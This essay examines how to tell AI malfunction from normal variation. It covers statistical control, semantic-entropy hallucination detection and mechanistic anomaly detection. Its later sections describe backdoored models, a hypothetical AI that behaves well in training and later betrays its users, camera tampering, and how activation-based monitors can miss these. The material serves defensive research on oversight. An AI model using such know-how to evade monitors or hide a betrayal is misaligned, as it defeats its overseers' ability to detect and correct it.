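Shewhart's notion of control corresponds to stability from day to day. Variation over repeated runs comes mostly from the random draw of tokens, and slightly from server load. The draw is part of how the system normally works, so this variation has a common cause. Deming gives radioactive decay as an example of a process in statistical control. Nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but the rate is steady. Similarly, a chatbot's next answer can be unpredictable even though the process that generates it has not changed.

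Sensitivity to wording is also part of the process as built, because rewording a question changes the model's input. It can still be a serious weakness. Someone who tests the second chatbot with one wording would conclude that it can give the correct date, but someone who uses the other wording would never get it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error stays the same from one run to the next. They kept each model fixed and usually collected at least 30 answers to every question, with a different random seed each time. For multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples that came before the question. They then divided the error into two parts:

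$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a chatbot that gets a station right 80% of the time has an average score of 0.8. Its squared bias is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and its total error is 0.20. A chatbot that always gets the same fifth of stations wrong also has an average error of 0.20, but all of it is bias. Hägele and colleagues used a squared measure like this for programming tasks, with a score of 1 when the model's code passed a test. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on probabilities.

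They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". In the example, it is 80% for the first chatbot and 0% for the second. It measures the composition of the errors, not their number, so a model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence.

The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. Errors were less consistent on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate, but variance made up a substantially larger share of their error. The larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones,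 although the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. High variance does not require that something has broken, although an industrial accident usually suggests this. The model and sampling method were the same in every run, so inconsistent errors could come from a process in statistical control. The division into bias and variance therefore differs from Deming's division into common and special causes, since most of a model's errors can be due to variance without any of them having a special cause.

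The division between bias and variance does help in choosing a remedy. In one experiment, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, then took groups of up to 32 answers and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the options. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, but bias did not change. Averaging would therefore help the chatbot that is right on four tries out of five, but not one that always says a goldfish remembers things for three seconds.

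Bias is also defined only relative to a target. For open-ended questions about AI safety, which had no single correct answer, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers varied. Variance can be measured without deciding what the system is supposed to do, so low variance alone is no evidence that the system is doing it.

### Semantic entropy

Because variation can be measured without an answer key, researchers have used it to look for false answers when nobody knows the true one. The best-known method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would be in the same group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups:

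$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If eight give 1874 and two give 1847, it is about 0.72 bits.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one in response to identical instructions. They excluded consistent errors caused by misconceptions in the training data.

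They tested six models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer would get a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy that ignored meaning averaged 0.691. Grouping by meaning could also go wrong. One model always gave the correct year for the launch of a television service but only sometimes added the day. The software treated these as different answers, so the model appeared uncertain even though it was right every time.

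Researchers have since mostly tried to make the method more sensitive or reduce the computation it needs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one successor, semantic entropy probes, which are meant to provide a similar signal with less computation. A more basic problem is how to interpret a low score. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, takes low semantic entropy to suggest that an answer is grounded in fact. This inference fails whenever a model repeats the same mistake, because its answers are then stable but wrong.

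Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that this happens often. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of tasks, from trivia to reading handwritten checks. Depending on the task, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model knew the answer. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven sets, no better than guessing, and about 0.62 on the other three.

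Some of this agreement may be an artifact of the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations. The 99% came from a set of financial summaries, and two summaries that differ in one figure can look nearly identical by that measure. On the same set, a method that used degrees of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4, so the answers probably did differ in ways that the grouping missed.

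The researchers also used the probabilities that the model gave to its text tokens, since a model can be uncertain about a word and still choose it every time. Their measure of this uncertainty helped on most tasks. But among the questions whose answers all fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the task, showed less uncertainty than the typical non-hallucinated case.

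*What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) separates false answers that vary across samples, which it calls semantic illusions, from what it calls confabulations, a term that Farquhar and colleagues use differently. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods missed about half of the confabulations. Of these methods, those that used a model's internal states detected confabulations best, which is a reason to examine those states as well as the model's answers.

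### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The strongest current models make so few errors on simple questions that a single test may not show how consistent they are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, some of them about pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

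The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4%. For one model, the share of families in which it succeeded at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share in which it succeeded consistently.

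Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is $0.97^4$, or about 89%. A four-run score in the high 80s does not imply that anything changed between runs. That score is still the more useful figure for a company that wants to automate a task and cannot check every result.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

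Kelly and colleagues score repeated runs of a single question separately from whole families, which helps distinguish a random slip from a weakness in one version. A second try may help if a model miscounts the mugs once in four tries, but if it always miscounts them when they are arranged in a circle, a second try will give the same wrong number. The researchers use "reliability" to mean consistently correct answers, not the stability of the servers, so the exam is not designed to catch a fault like the Tuesday garbling. Because answers must be correct as well as consistent, a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version of a question would score zero despite being perfectly stable.

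### Stable faults and harmless changes

A process can be both broken and stable, like the bathroom scales with a bent spring. Deming's list of common causes includes machines whose settings are "chronically inaccurate". He used the distinction between common and special causes mainly to decide who should act, so calling a bad setting a common cause does not excuse it. An individual worker cannot correct a setting that the crew responsible for the machines has left wrong for years. But by the stability criterion the machine would not be malfunctioning, because it has not departed from its usual pattern.

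A control chart can show a fault as normal if its limits are calculated from faulty output. If nobody noticed the misconfigured server for a month, and an engineer then calculated new limits from that month's output, the chart would be centered on 40 garbled answers a day, with limits of about 21 and 59. When somebody restored the old setting, the count would fall to about 10, below the lower limit, and the chart would flag the repair as abnormal.

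Deliberate improvements have the same effect. Deming charted a beginner's golf scores, which were erratic before a course of lessons and then became steady and lower (better) because the lessons had changed the system. If an update reduces the station chatbot's error rate from 20% to 12%, the new rate falls below the chart's lower limit of 16.2%, but nobody would call the correct dates malfunctions. The engineers would calculate new limits. However, the same update might also cut off the last sentence of long answers, and the new limits would then include that fault. To notice it, the engineers would need to compare the system with what they meant the update to do, not just with its recent output.

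A special cause may also lie outside the system that seems to be at fault. Deming studied 150 truck drivers who had made 617 mistakes in a year, or about four each. If chance alone had distributed the mistakes, hardly any driver would have made 12 or more, but seven did. Deming advised the company to look into those seven drivers' work before criticizing them, and they turned out to have unusually difficult routes or high mileage.

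A chatbot's users can put it in the same position as the drivers. The chatbot that does worse on small stations than on large ones gets 3.8% of commuters' questions wrong, so the upper limit for 1,000 answers a day is about 5.6%. If visitors to a railway museum replace the commuters, the error rate rises to 18.2%, which is far above the limit and sets off an alarm. The alarm correctly signals a change, but the change is in the questions. Engineers could check this by asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions every day.

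Some systems are also meant to vary their output. A chatbot that makes up bedtime stories should not tell the same one every night. If a bug fixed its random seed, the same request would always produce the same story, and this perfect stability would be the malfunction. Shewhart's version of the criterion would detect it, because it compares the amount of variation with the usual amount, and a chart of how many different stories the chatbot tells in a week would show a sudden drop. A rule that answers should always agree is sensible for questions with one right answer, but it would give the wrong result here.

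### The right level and spread

Deming did not think control was enough for a manufacturer either. The aim was to achieve and maintain statistical control "at the right level and spread". For the station chatbot, the level is its usual error rate and the spread is how much its answers vary. Both can be measured from the process data, but what they should be depends on the chatbot's function, what its makers have promised and what people can justifiably expect. A chatbot that gets 20% of dates wrong every day is stable, but it is functioning soundly only if 80% accuracy is good enough for the job.

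Stability is also informative only if the process was sound when the comparison began. A year of steady output does not establish this, as the bathroom scales example shows. Engineers need an independent check at the start, such as comparing each server's settings with the intended ones, or running documents with known endings through the software to see whether the last pages survive. After that, an unexpected change is good evidence of a malfunction if its cause lies within the system and nobody intended its effect.

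Even then, the evidence is about the process as a whole. Of the 40 garbled answers on the Tuesday, about 10 would probably have occurred anyway, because random sampling occasionally selects a stray character. The other 30 or so came from the wrong setting. All 40 may look the same to users, and the chart does not show which ones the setting caused. An engineer would have to find out how the system produced each answer to sort them.

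## Judging malfunction by the internal mechanism

Under the mechanism criterion, only about 30 of the 40 garbled answers count as malfunctions, because the wrong setting produced them through a different internal mechanism from the one that normally produces stray characters.

A correct answer can also be suspect under this criterion. A chatbot might give 1874 because its weights link that year to the station, or because a phone number in the user's message contains those digits. The answer is right either way, but only the first mechanism is likely to work for other stations.

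In AI safety, the search for outputs with an abnormal origin is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers want it mainly for cases where people cannot tell from the output whether something has gone wrong. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* gives the example of an OpenAI experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

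### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model represents internally but does not show in its output.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner can use the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the model may predict the same pictures for a plan that keeps the diamond safe and for one in which somebody tampers with the cameras. The proposal for telling them apart has three steps:

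1. Gather situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those situations.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new situation, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it does not, treat the plan as suspect.

A steady picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern, since millions of pixels have to fit together and several cameras have to agree. One explanation is that training rewarded accurate predictions, and real diamonds tend to stay where they are. Christiano wants an explanation that refers only to the weights and the inputs, because the weights determine what the model does, regardless of how training produced them. In this respect, his proposal is closer to causal-role theories of function than to selected-effects theories.

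Suppose the model predicts the pictures by simulating light that bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, this explanation no longer applies. The pictures now match because the thief designed the fake to reflect light in the same way. The explanation would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. The arrangement of atoms normally lasts because small disturbances are too weak to change it, but the swap is a huge disturbance that the thief engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC suggests that if a thief did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define what the thief did as not stealing it.

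In the general version, $f(x)$ is some property of the model's output for input $x$, and $E[f]$ is its average over the trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the aim is to determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - E[f]$ comes from the reasons that normally make $f$ vary. An ordinary outlier detector flags strange inputs, but this one is meant to flag inputs only when the model handles them in a strange way, regardless of how strange the inputs themselves are.

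In many cases, a language model can produce the same output through two different processes. In one of ARC's examples, a model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model could write the same sentence whether it lacks the correct answer or has it and also represents the character as ignorant or dishonest.

### Ruling out rare reasons

A large model probably has many reasons for predicting a diamond on camera, and nobody has a list of the bad ones. ARC's simplest way around this is to suppose that there are $N$ separate reasons, and that reason $k$ accounts for the trusted outputs with probability $p_k$. Whoever prepared the trusted data has to be confident that bad reasons make up at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set $S$ of reasons is then "plausibly good" if it covers nearly everything:

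$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

The procedure flags a new output if at least one plausibly good set does not explain it.

Suppose that, on trusted questions, the station chatbot gets the year from its weights 97% of the time, works it out from another date in the question 2.5% of the time, and copies an unrelated number 0.5% of the time. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, so the threshold is 99%. The first two reasons cover 99.5%, so they form a plausibly good set, and the procedure flags any year that the chatbot copied. It does not flag a year that the chatbot calculated, because the other two reasons cover only 97.5%.

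This test would be workable if anyone could extract the list of reasons from a real model. In 2022 ARC did not have an adequate definition of an explanation, let alone a way to find one automatically. Existing detectors therefore use cruder substitutes.

### Distance from the trusted cases

The commonest substitute uses activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way from the input to the output. Engineers run the model on a trusted set of inputs, on which they believe it works normally, and record the activations. They then calculate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If $x$ now stands for the activations on a new input, its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set is

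$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The formula accounts for which combinations of activations are usual. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that sets both to 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input that sets one to 2 and the other to −2 has a distance of about 8.9, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

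Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this detector and many others on models with two known ways of answering. A model answered as well as it could if the prompt named a character from one group. For characters from another group, it used an unreliable rule that sometimes gave the right answer. The detectors had to pick out the answers that came from the unreliable rule.

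The researchers deliberately kept the trusted set narrow, using only normal answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four characters' names. The test used the hardest quarter and different names. As in the tests of semantic entropy, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
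| Comparison with the nearest trusted activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance between the estimated effects of the model's parts on its answer | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| A detector that also had the whole batch of test cases, without labels | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between subjects. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector for each model scored 1.000. On questions about the populations of cities, no detector scored above 0.581 with Llama, although the detectors averaged 0.909 with Mistral. The detectors also did poorly with Llama on three other sets of questions, but Llama had not learned to answer those in two different ways, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

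The Mahalanobis detector's results with Mistral support the whole approach. It scored 0.828 on questions where both ways of answering led to the same answer, and 0.790 where they led to different ones. It could therefore often identify a correct answer that came from the unreliable rule, which nobody could do by checking the answer.

It is less certain that the detectors were responding to the mechanism. In an earlier version of the experiment, EleutherAI, the group behind this research, got an average score of 0.95, but the prompts used the same two names throughout, so a detector could succeed just by detecting which name was present. Varying the names made the task harder on some sets of questions. Even with varied names, a difference in activations may show only that two inputs are about different things. Agreement between detectors adds little evidence, because Johnston and colleagues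 found that most methods that use activations draw nearly the same distinctions. Scores from two of these methods correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis detector.

Activations can also look normal when the output is abnormal. EleutherAI tested the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images. It scored about 0.8 with a standard image classifier but no better than chance with one designed to resist such attacks.

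### Shared dependence on the weights

If two answers come from the same mechanism, small changes to the weights should affect them in similar ways. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) apply this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* to build a detector that does not use activations. They adapt influence functions, a statistical tool normally used to estimate how a training example affected a model's behavior.

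Their method nudges the weights at random, hundreds or thousands of times, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each nudge, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. Since nobody may know the right answer to the new input, the loss measures how far the model has moved away from its own original answer, $\hat{y}$. The score is the average correlation between the losses:

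$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted inputs and $w$ are the nudged weights. A low score means none of the trusted inputs explains much of the new answer.

For example, an image classifier might recognize airplanes partly by their wings. A nudge that spoils its ability to detect wings will raise the loss on most photographs of airplanes. If the classifier labels some other picture "airplane" because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, the same nudge will barely change the loss on that picture.

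The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear when the input contains a particular trigger. They suit this purpose because the researchers know which outputs came from the hidden behavior. The scores below are for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and mean the same as those in the previous table.

| Test case | Mahalanobis distance | Best other method using activations | Correlated losses |
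|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase as the trigger | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A trigger that depends on the meaning of the text | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A model with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defenses for image classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for stopping attacks and lower ratings for losing accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93, and the best existing method averaged 0.83.

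These results are much better than those from the quirky models, but backdoors may be an unusually favorable case. To go unnoticed, a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore depend mostly on combinations of weights that ordinary inputs hardly use, which is why its losses do not change along with the others. They confirmed this in a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, but caution that larger models may differ. An accidental fault does not have to leave ordinary performance intact. If a bug in a training program made a chatbot confuse the 4 and the 7 in every date, the wrong dates could depend on much the same weights as the right ones.

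The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the methods that use activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on everything and using their method to check what it flags.

Neither kind of detector covers the whole process that generates an output. If an answer is garbled because of a fault in a server setting and not in the weights, the activations and losses will both look normal when engineers rerun the question on a correctly configured machine.

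### Measurement and mechanism anomalies

An output can also look abnormal because somebody recorded it wrongly. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, separate this from a real change in the process. They give every quantity $j$ a true value $X^*_j$ and a recorded value $X_j$:

$$X^*_j = (1-Z_j)\,f_j(\mathrm{Pa}^*_j, U_j) + Z_j\,O^{\text{mech}}_j$$

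$$X_j = (1-W_j)\,X^*_j + W_j\,O^{\text{meas}}_j$$

Normally $Z_j$ and $W_j$ are both 0. The mechanism $f_j$ then sets the true value from its causes $\mathrm{Pa}^*_j$ and random noise $U_j$, and the record is accurate. In a mechanism anomaly, $Z_j$ is 1 and a value from elsewhere replaces the one $f_j$ would have set. In a measurement anomaly, $W_j$ is 1 and only the record changes.

A change in the true value affects whatever depends on it, but a mistake in recording the value affects nothing else. Suppose a log of the station chatbot's answers lists a station's opening year as 1847 and its 150th anniversary as 2024. The anniversary fits 1874, so the logging software most likely garbled the year. If the 2024 anniversary were logged as the 177th, the chatbot itself probably had the wrong year.

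Suhr and colleagues tried their method on 5,000 taxi rides in New York. One record listed a 12-second ride as 9.4 miles long. The fare was $2.50 and the ride ended almost where it began, so the distance was clearly a measurement error. The mechanism anomalies included a fare of $220 for a ride of less than a minute, possibly a fraud. But the method put two rides at the $52 flat fare for Kennedy Airport in the same category. Their price did come from a different mechanism, because it did not depend on distance or time, but the taxi company was charging what it was supposed to.

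An anomaly in the mechanism is therefore not necessarily a malfunction. An error in a quantity also can't be distinguished from an error in recording it when the quantity has no further effects. If the chatbot's whole answer is "1847", nothing else in the log can show whether the chatbot or the log is wrong, and Suhr and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of the same kind would not settle it.

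Suhr and colleagues analyze tables of data with a known or estimated causal structure, not the inside of a neural network, and they use "mechanism" more narrowly than ARC does. They would call a camera's picture a measurement anomaly if somebody hung a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and left the diamond alone. ARC's procedure should still flag the picture, because the diamond would appear on camera for an abnormal reason.

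### Frequency again

All these methods set their standard of normality by counting. In ARC's procedure, a reason becomes suspect when it accounts for less than $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. Suhr and colleagues assume that most of their data are free of anomalies. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, 2026) proposes a detector that flags inputs for which artificial neurons produce values outside their normal range, which depends on the training data.

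The cutoff is often based on frequency too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention the option of setting it so that 5% of the trusted inputs would fail. For 10,000 of the chatbot's answers on the Tuesday, that cutoff would flag about 500 sound answers and catch at most 4 garbled ones.

So the mechanism criterion still depends partly on frequency, and choosing the trusted set raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference class. But it counts how often a mechanism operates in the trusted set, not how often an output occurs in use. In the language-model tests of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, half of the inputs triggered the backdoor, and the detector still identified them. A control chart with limits calculated from that half-faulty output would have shown nothing wrong.

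This protection depends on the trusted set being trustworthy. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues put the trigger into 5% of the trusted images, the score of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878, because the detector had started to treat the trigger's abnormal mechanism as normal. When they used a different trigger for the 5%, the score did not change. They acknowledge that users have to trust the mechanisms behind the trusted outputs as well as the outputs themselves, but a person who could already verify those mechanisms would have less need of a detector.

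### When the usual mechanism is at fault

Suppose a chatbot answers factual questions by giving whatever answer was most common in its training text. It will correctly say that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and incorrectly say that a goldfish remembers things for three seconds. The same mechanism produces both answers, so no anomaly detector should flag the goldfish answer. A detector might separate false answers from true ones if they involved different internal features, but the criterion doesn't guarantee such a difference.

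The same difficulty arises in a case that worries ARC much more, where an AI system behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, and later turns on its users. Christiano hoped the detector would catch the change. In training, the system's answers vary with its internal picture of the world, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed. After the betrayal, they vary with what is useful to the system. These would be two different mechanisms, even if they used the same parts of the network.

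David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post from later that year. Such a system could betray people for its usual reason, which was always to gain as much power as possible. A narrower definition of the usual reason would count the betrayal as abnormal, but might also flag many harmless actions in unfamiliar situations. The system might also have done small, unnoticed harm in training, so that the trusted set would contain the bad mechanism. Matolcsi does not rule out a definition that avoids both problems, but never understood why ARC expected one to exist.

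### Unusual mechanisms that work

Many good outputs have unusual origins, such as the flat taxi fare. Another example would be a station's opening year, correctly worked out from the age of its oldest clock by a chatbot that had never needed to calculate a date. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behavior as one of the core problems of the approach.

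Christiano recognized the problem from the start. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops the thief, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data include no attempted robberies, the detector may be as likely to flag the clever defense as the tampering. One of ARC's several replies is that an AI system that uses only familiar mechanisms could still do things that no human could, so the restriction would limit it less than it seems. Another is that flagging everything unfamiliar for people to look at may be enough to catch betrayals.

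The most ambitious reply uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defense works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, as they do when no one tries to steal it. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree for a reason unrelated to the diamond. The detector should therefore check whether the readings agree for the normal reason, rather than whether each reading has its normal cause. This test would flag tampering but not a novel defense. ARC postponed the details until it had a better account of explanations.

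Matolcsi doubts that any such boundary will hold. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to see why a detector that flags tampering would classify this as the usual reason for the diamond being there. ARC's researchers generally expected false alarms in cases this strange. Matolcsi also feared them whenever a thief brought a slightly different kind of drill, but added that the disagreement was hard to pin down without a working algorithm.

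ARC's later proposal treats a plan as suspect if removing some part of it would make the sensors contradict one another. If the AI system locked the vault, removing that action would let the thief in, and every camera would show an empty vault. If the system instead faked the pictures from two cameras, removing one of the fakes would make the cameras disagree.

Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea but sees four difficulties. Nobody has worked out how to remove part of a plan in a principled way, or how this relates to ARC's work on explanations. The number of possible parts grows very fast (a plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets), though an efficient search might get around this. An AI system could hire people to do the tampering, and removing the hiring would then remove all of the tampering. Finally, if the thief is trying to tamper with the cameras, an honest system has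 to defend each of them. Removing half of its defenses would leave some cameras showing the truth and others not, so the detector would flag an honest system. ARC accepts that this last difficulty is a weakness.

### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

ARC's procedure requires somebody to divide a model's workings into reasons, and the verdict can depend on how they do it. In the station example, getting the year from the weights was a single reason that covered 97% of answers. Someone could instead divide it into 1,000 equally common reasons, one for each small group of stations, so that each covered less than 0.1% of answers. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the procedure could leave out any one of these reasons and still have a plausibly good set, so it would flag every answer that came from the weights.

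ARC gives a similar example with a billion kinds of object permanence, and considers such false alarms manageable if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But it says that the method depends crucially on which divisions are allowed. If any collection of cases can count as a reason, some collection will always make a given output look good. An account of what each component is supposed to do would help to choose the divisions, but philosophers disagree about whether a network's components have functions.

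ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. The test checks whether $n$ divides $a^n - a$ for some whole number $a$ smaller than $n$. Primes pass for every $a$, but so do rare non-primes called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Whether primes and Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat test by one mechanism or two depends on how general an explanation we want. We can explain them separately. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors except 1, while 561 passes because of a coincidence, which is that subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560. We can also explain both with a single condition. A number $n$ passes for every $a$ if no prime factor occurs twice and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime factor $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially,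 because its only prime factor is itself.

ARC was mainly interested in whether a fast procedure can always tell two different mechanisms apart. Mathematicians now have tests that do this for primes, though they used a simpler test for many years. ARC knew of no clear case in which it was impossible, but gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that fast procedures can always do this is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This was partly because nobody could define "distinct mechanisms" precisely, which also made it hard to look for counterexamples.

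In a more recent account of the research program, a member of ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part that is mostly on hold. According to this account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Some of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

Most of ARC's effort now goes into finding explanations. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the main obstacle, which is deciding what to explain and what to take as given. If a model follows "Barack" with "Obama", the only explanation needed is that the training text did the same. But if researchers also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the data, the explanation will miss what they wanted to find. In a 2026 reply to the post, an ARC researcher wrote that the line is now much clearer. The aim is to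 explain everything that happens inside the computation and take only simple facts about the data as given. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the organization, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

ARC has also considered an easier problem, called safe distillation, in which the definition of an anomaly is clear. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one can answer the same questions, and an anomaly is any case in which their answers would differ. The detector has to find these cases by examining the fast model, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that this is feasible, because the two models may reach the same answer in completely different ways. A fast chess program and an exhaustive search of every possible game often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching the program's activations to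 steps in the search. Safe distillation also defines an anomaly by whether the answer differs from the trusted one, whatever mechanism produced it. Examining the fast model's internals would only be a quick way to detect that difference.

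## Common errors from a stable process

Most of the false answers that chatbots give have nothing to do with a misconfigured server. The weights, settings and hardware are as the developers left them, and the chatbot still gives the wrong year for a station or credits a paper to somebody who did not write it. Many people conclude that such hallucinations are not malfunctions. United Nations University, for instance, calls a hallucination "a prediction error rooted in its core design". The reasoning has three steps:

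1. A language model produces true and false answers by the same process.
2. A malfunction is a departure from the process by which a thing normally works.
3. Therefore, a false answer is not a malfunction.

The conclusion follows only if "process" means the same thing in both premises. The word could refer to the general method of predicting one token at a time, to the weights and settings of a particular chatbot, or to the internal steps that led to a single answer.

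### How sound training leads to false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the first premise. It proves that pre-training can be expected to produce false statements even if the training text contains none.

The proof connects writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Suppose all plausible statements belong either to a set $V$ of valid ones or to a set $E$ of errors. A test draws half its statements from the kind of text the model is meant to match, all of it valid, and the other half at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise as rejected. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the probability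 $\mathrm{err}$ that the model writes an error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the text the model is meant to match.

Suppose the text consists of equally common statements about when 100 stations opened, and each station opened in one of the 101 years from 1830 to 1930. There are then 100 true statements and 10,000 false ones, so the cutoff is 1 in 10,000. The training sample gives the dates of only 80 stations, which the model learns perfectly. It writes about each of the other 20 just as often, but it has no information about their dates, so it gives all 101 years the same probability.

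Each statement about those 20 stations has a probability of $0.01/101$, or 1 in 10,100. That is just below the cutoff, so the model rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.1. Accepted statements make up 80% of both the model's writing and the full text, so $\delta$ is 0, and

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2 \times 0.1 - \frac{100}{10{,}000} - 0 = 0.19$$

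The actual error rate is slightly higher, at $0.2 \times 100/101$, or about 19.8%.

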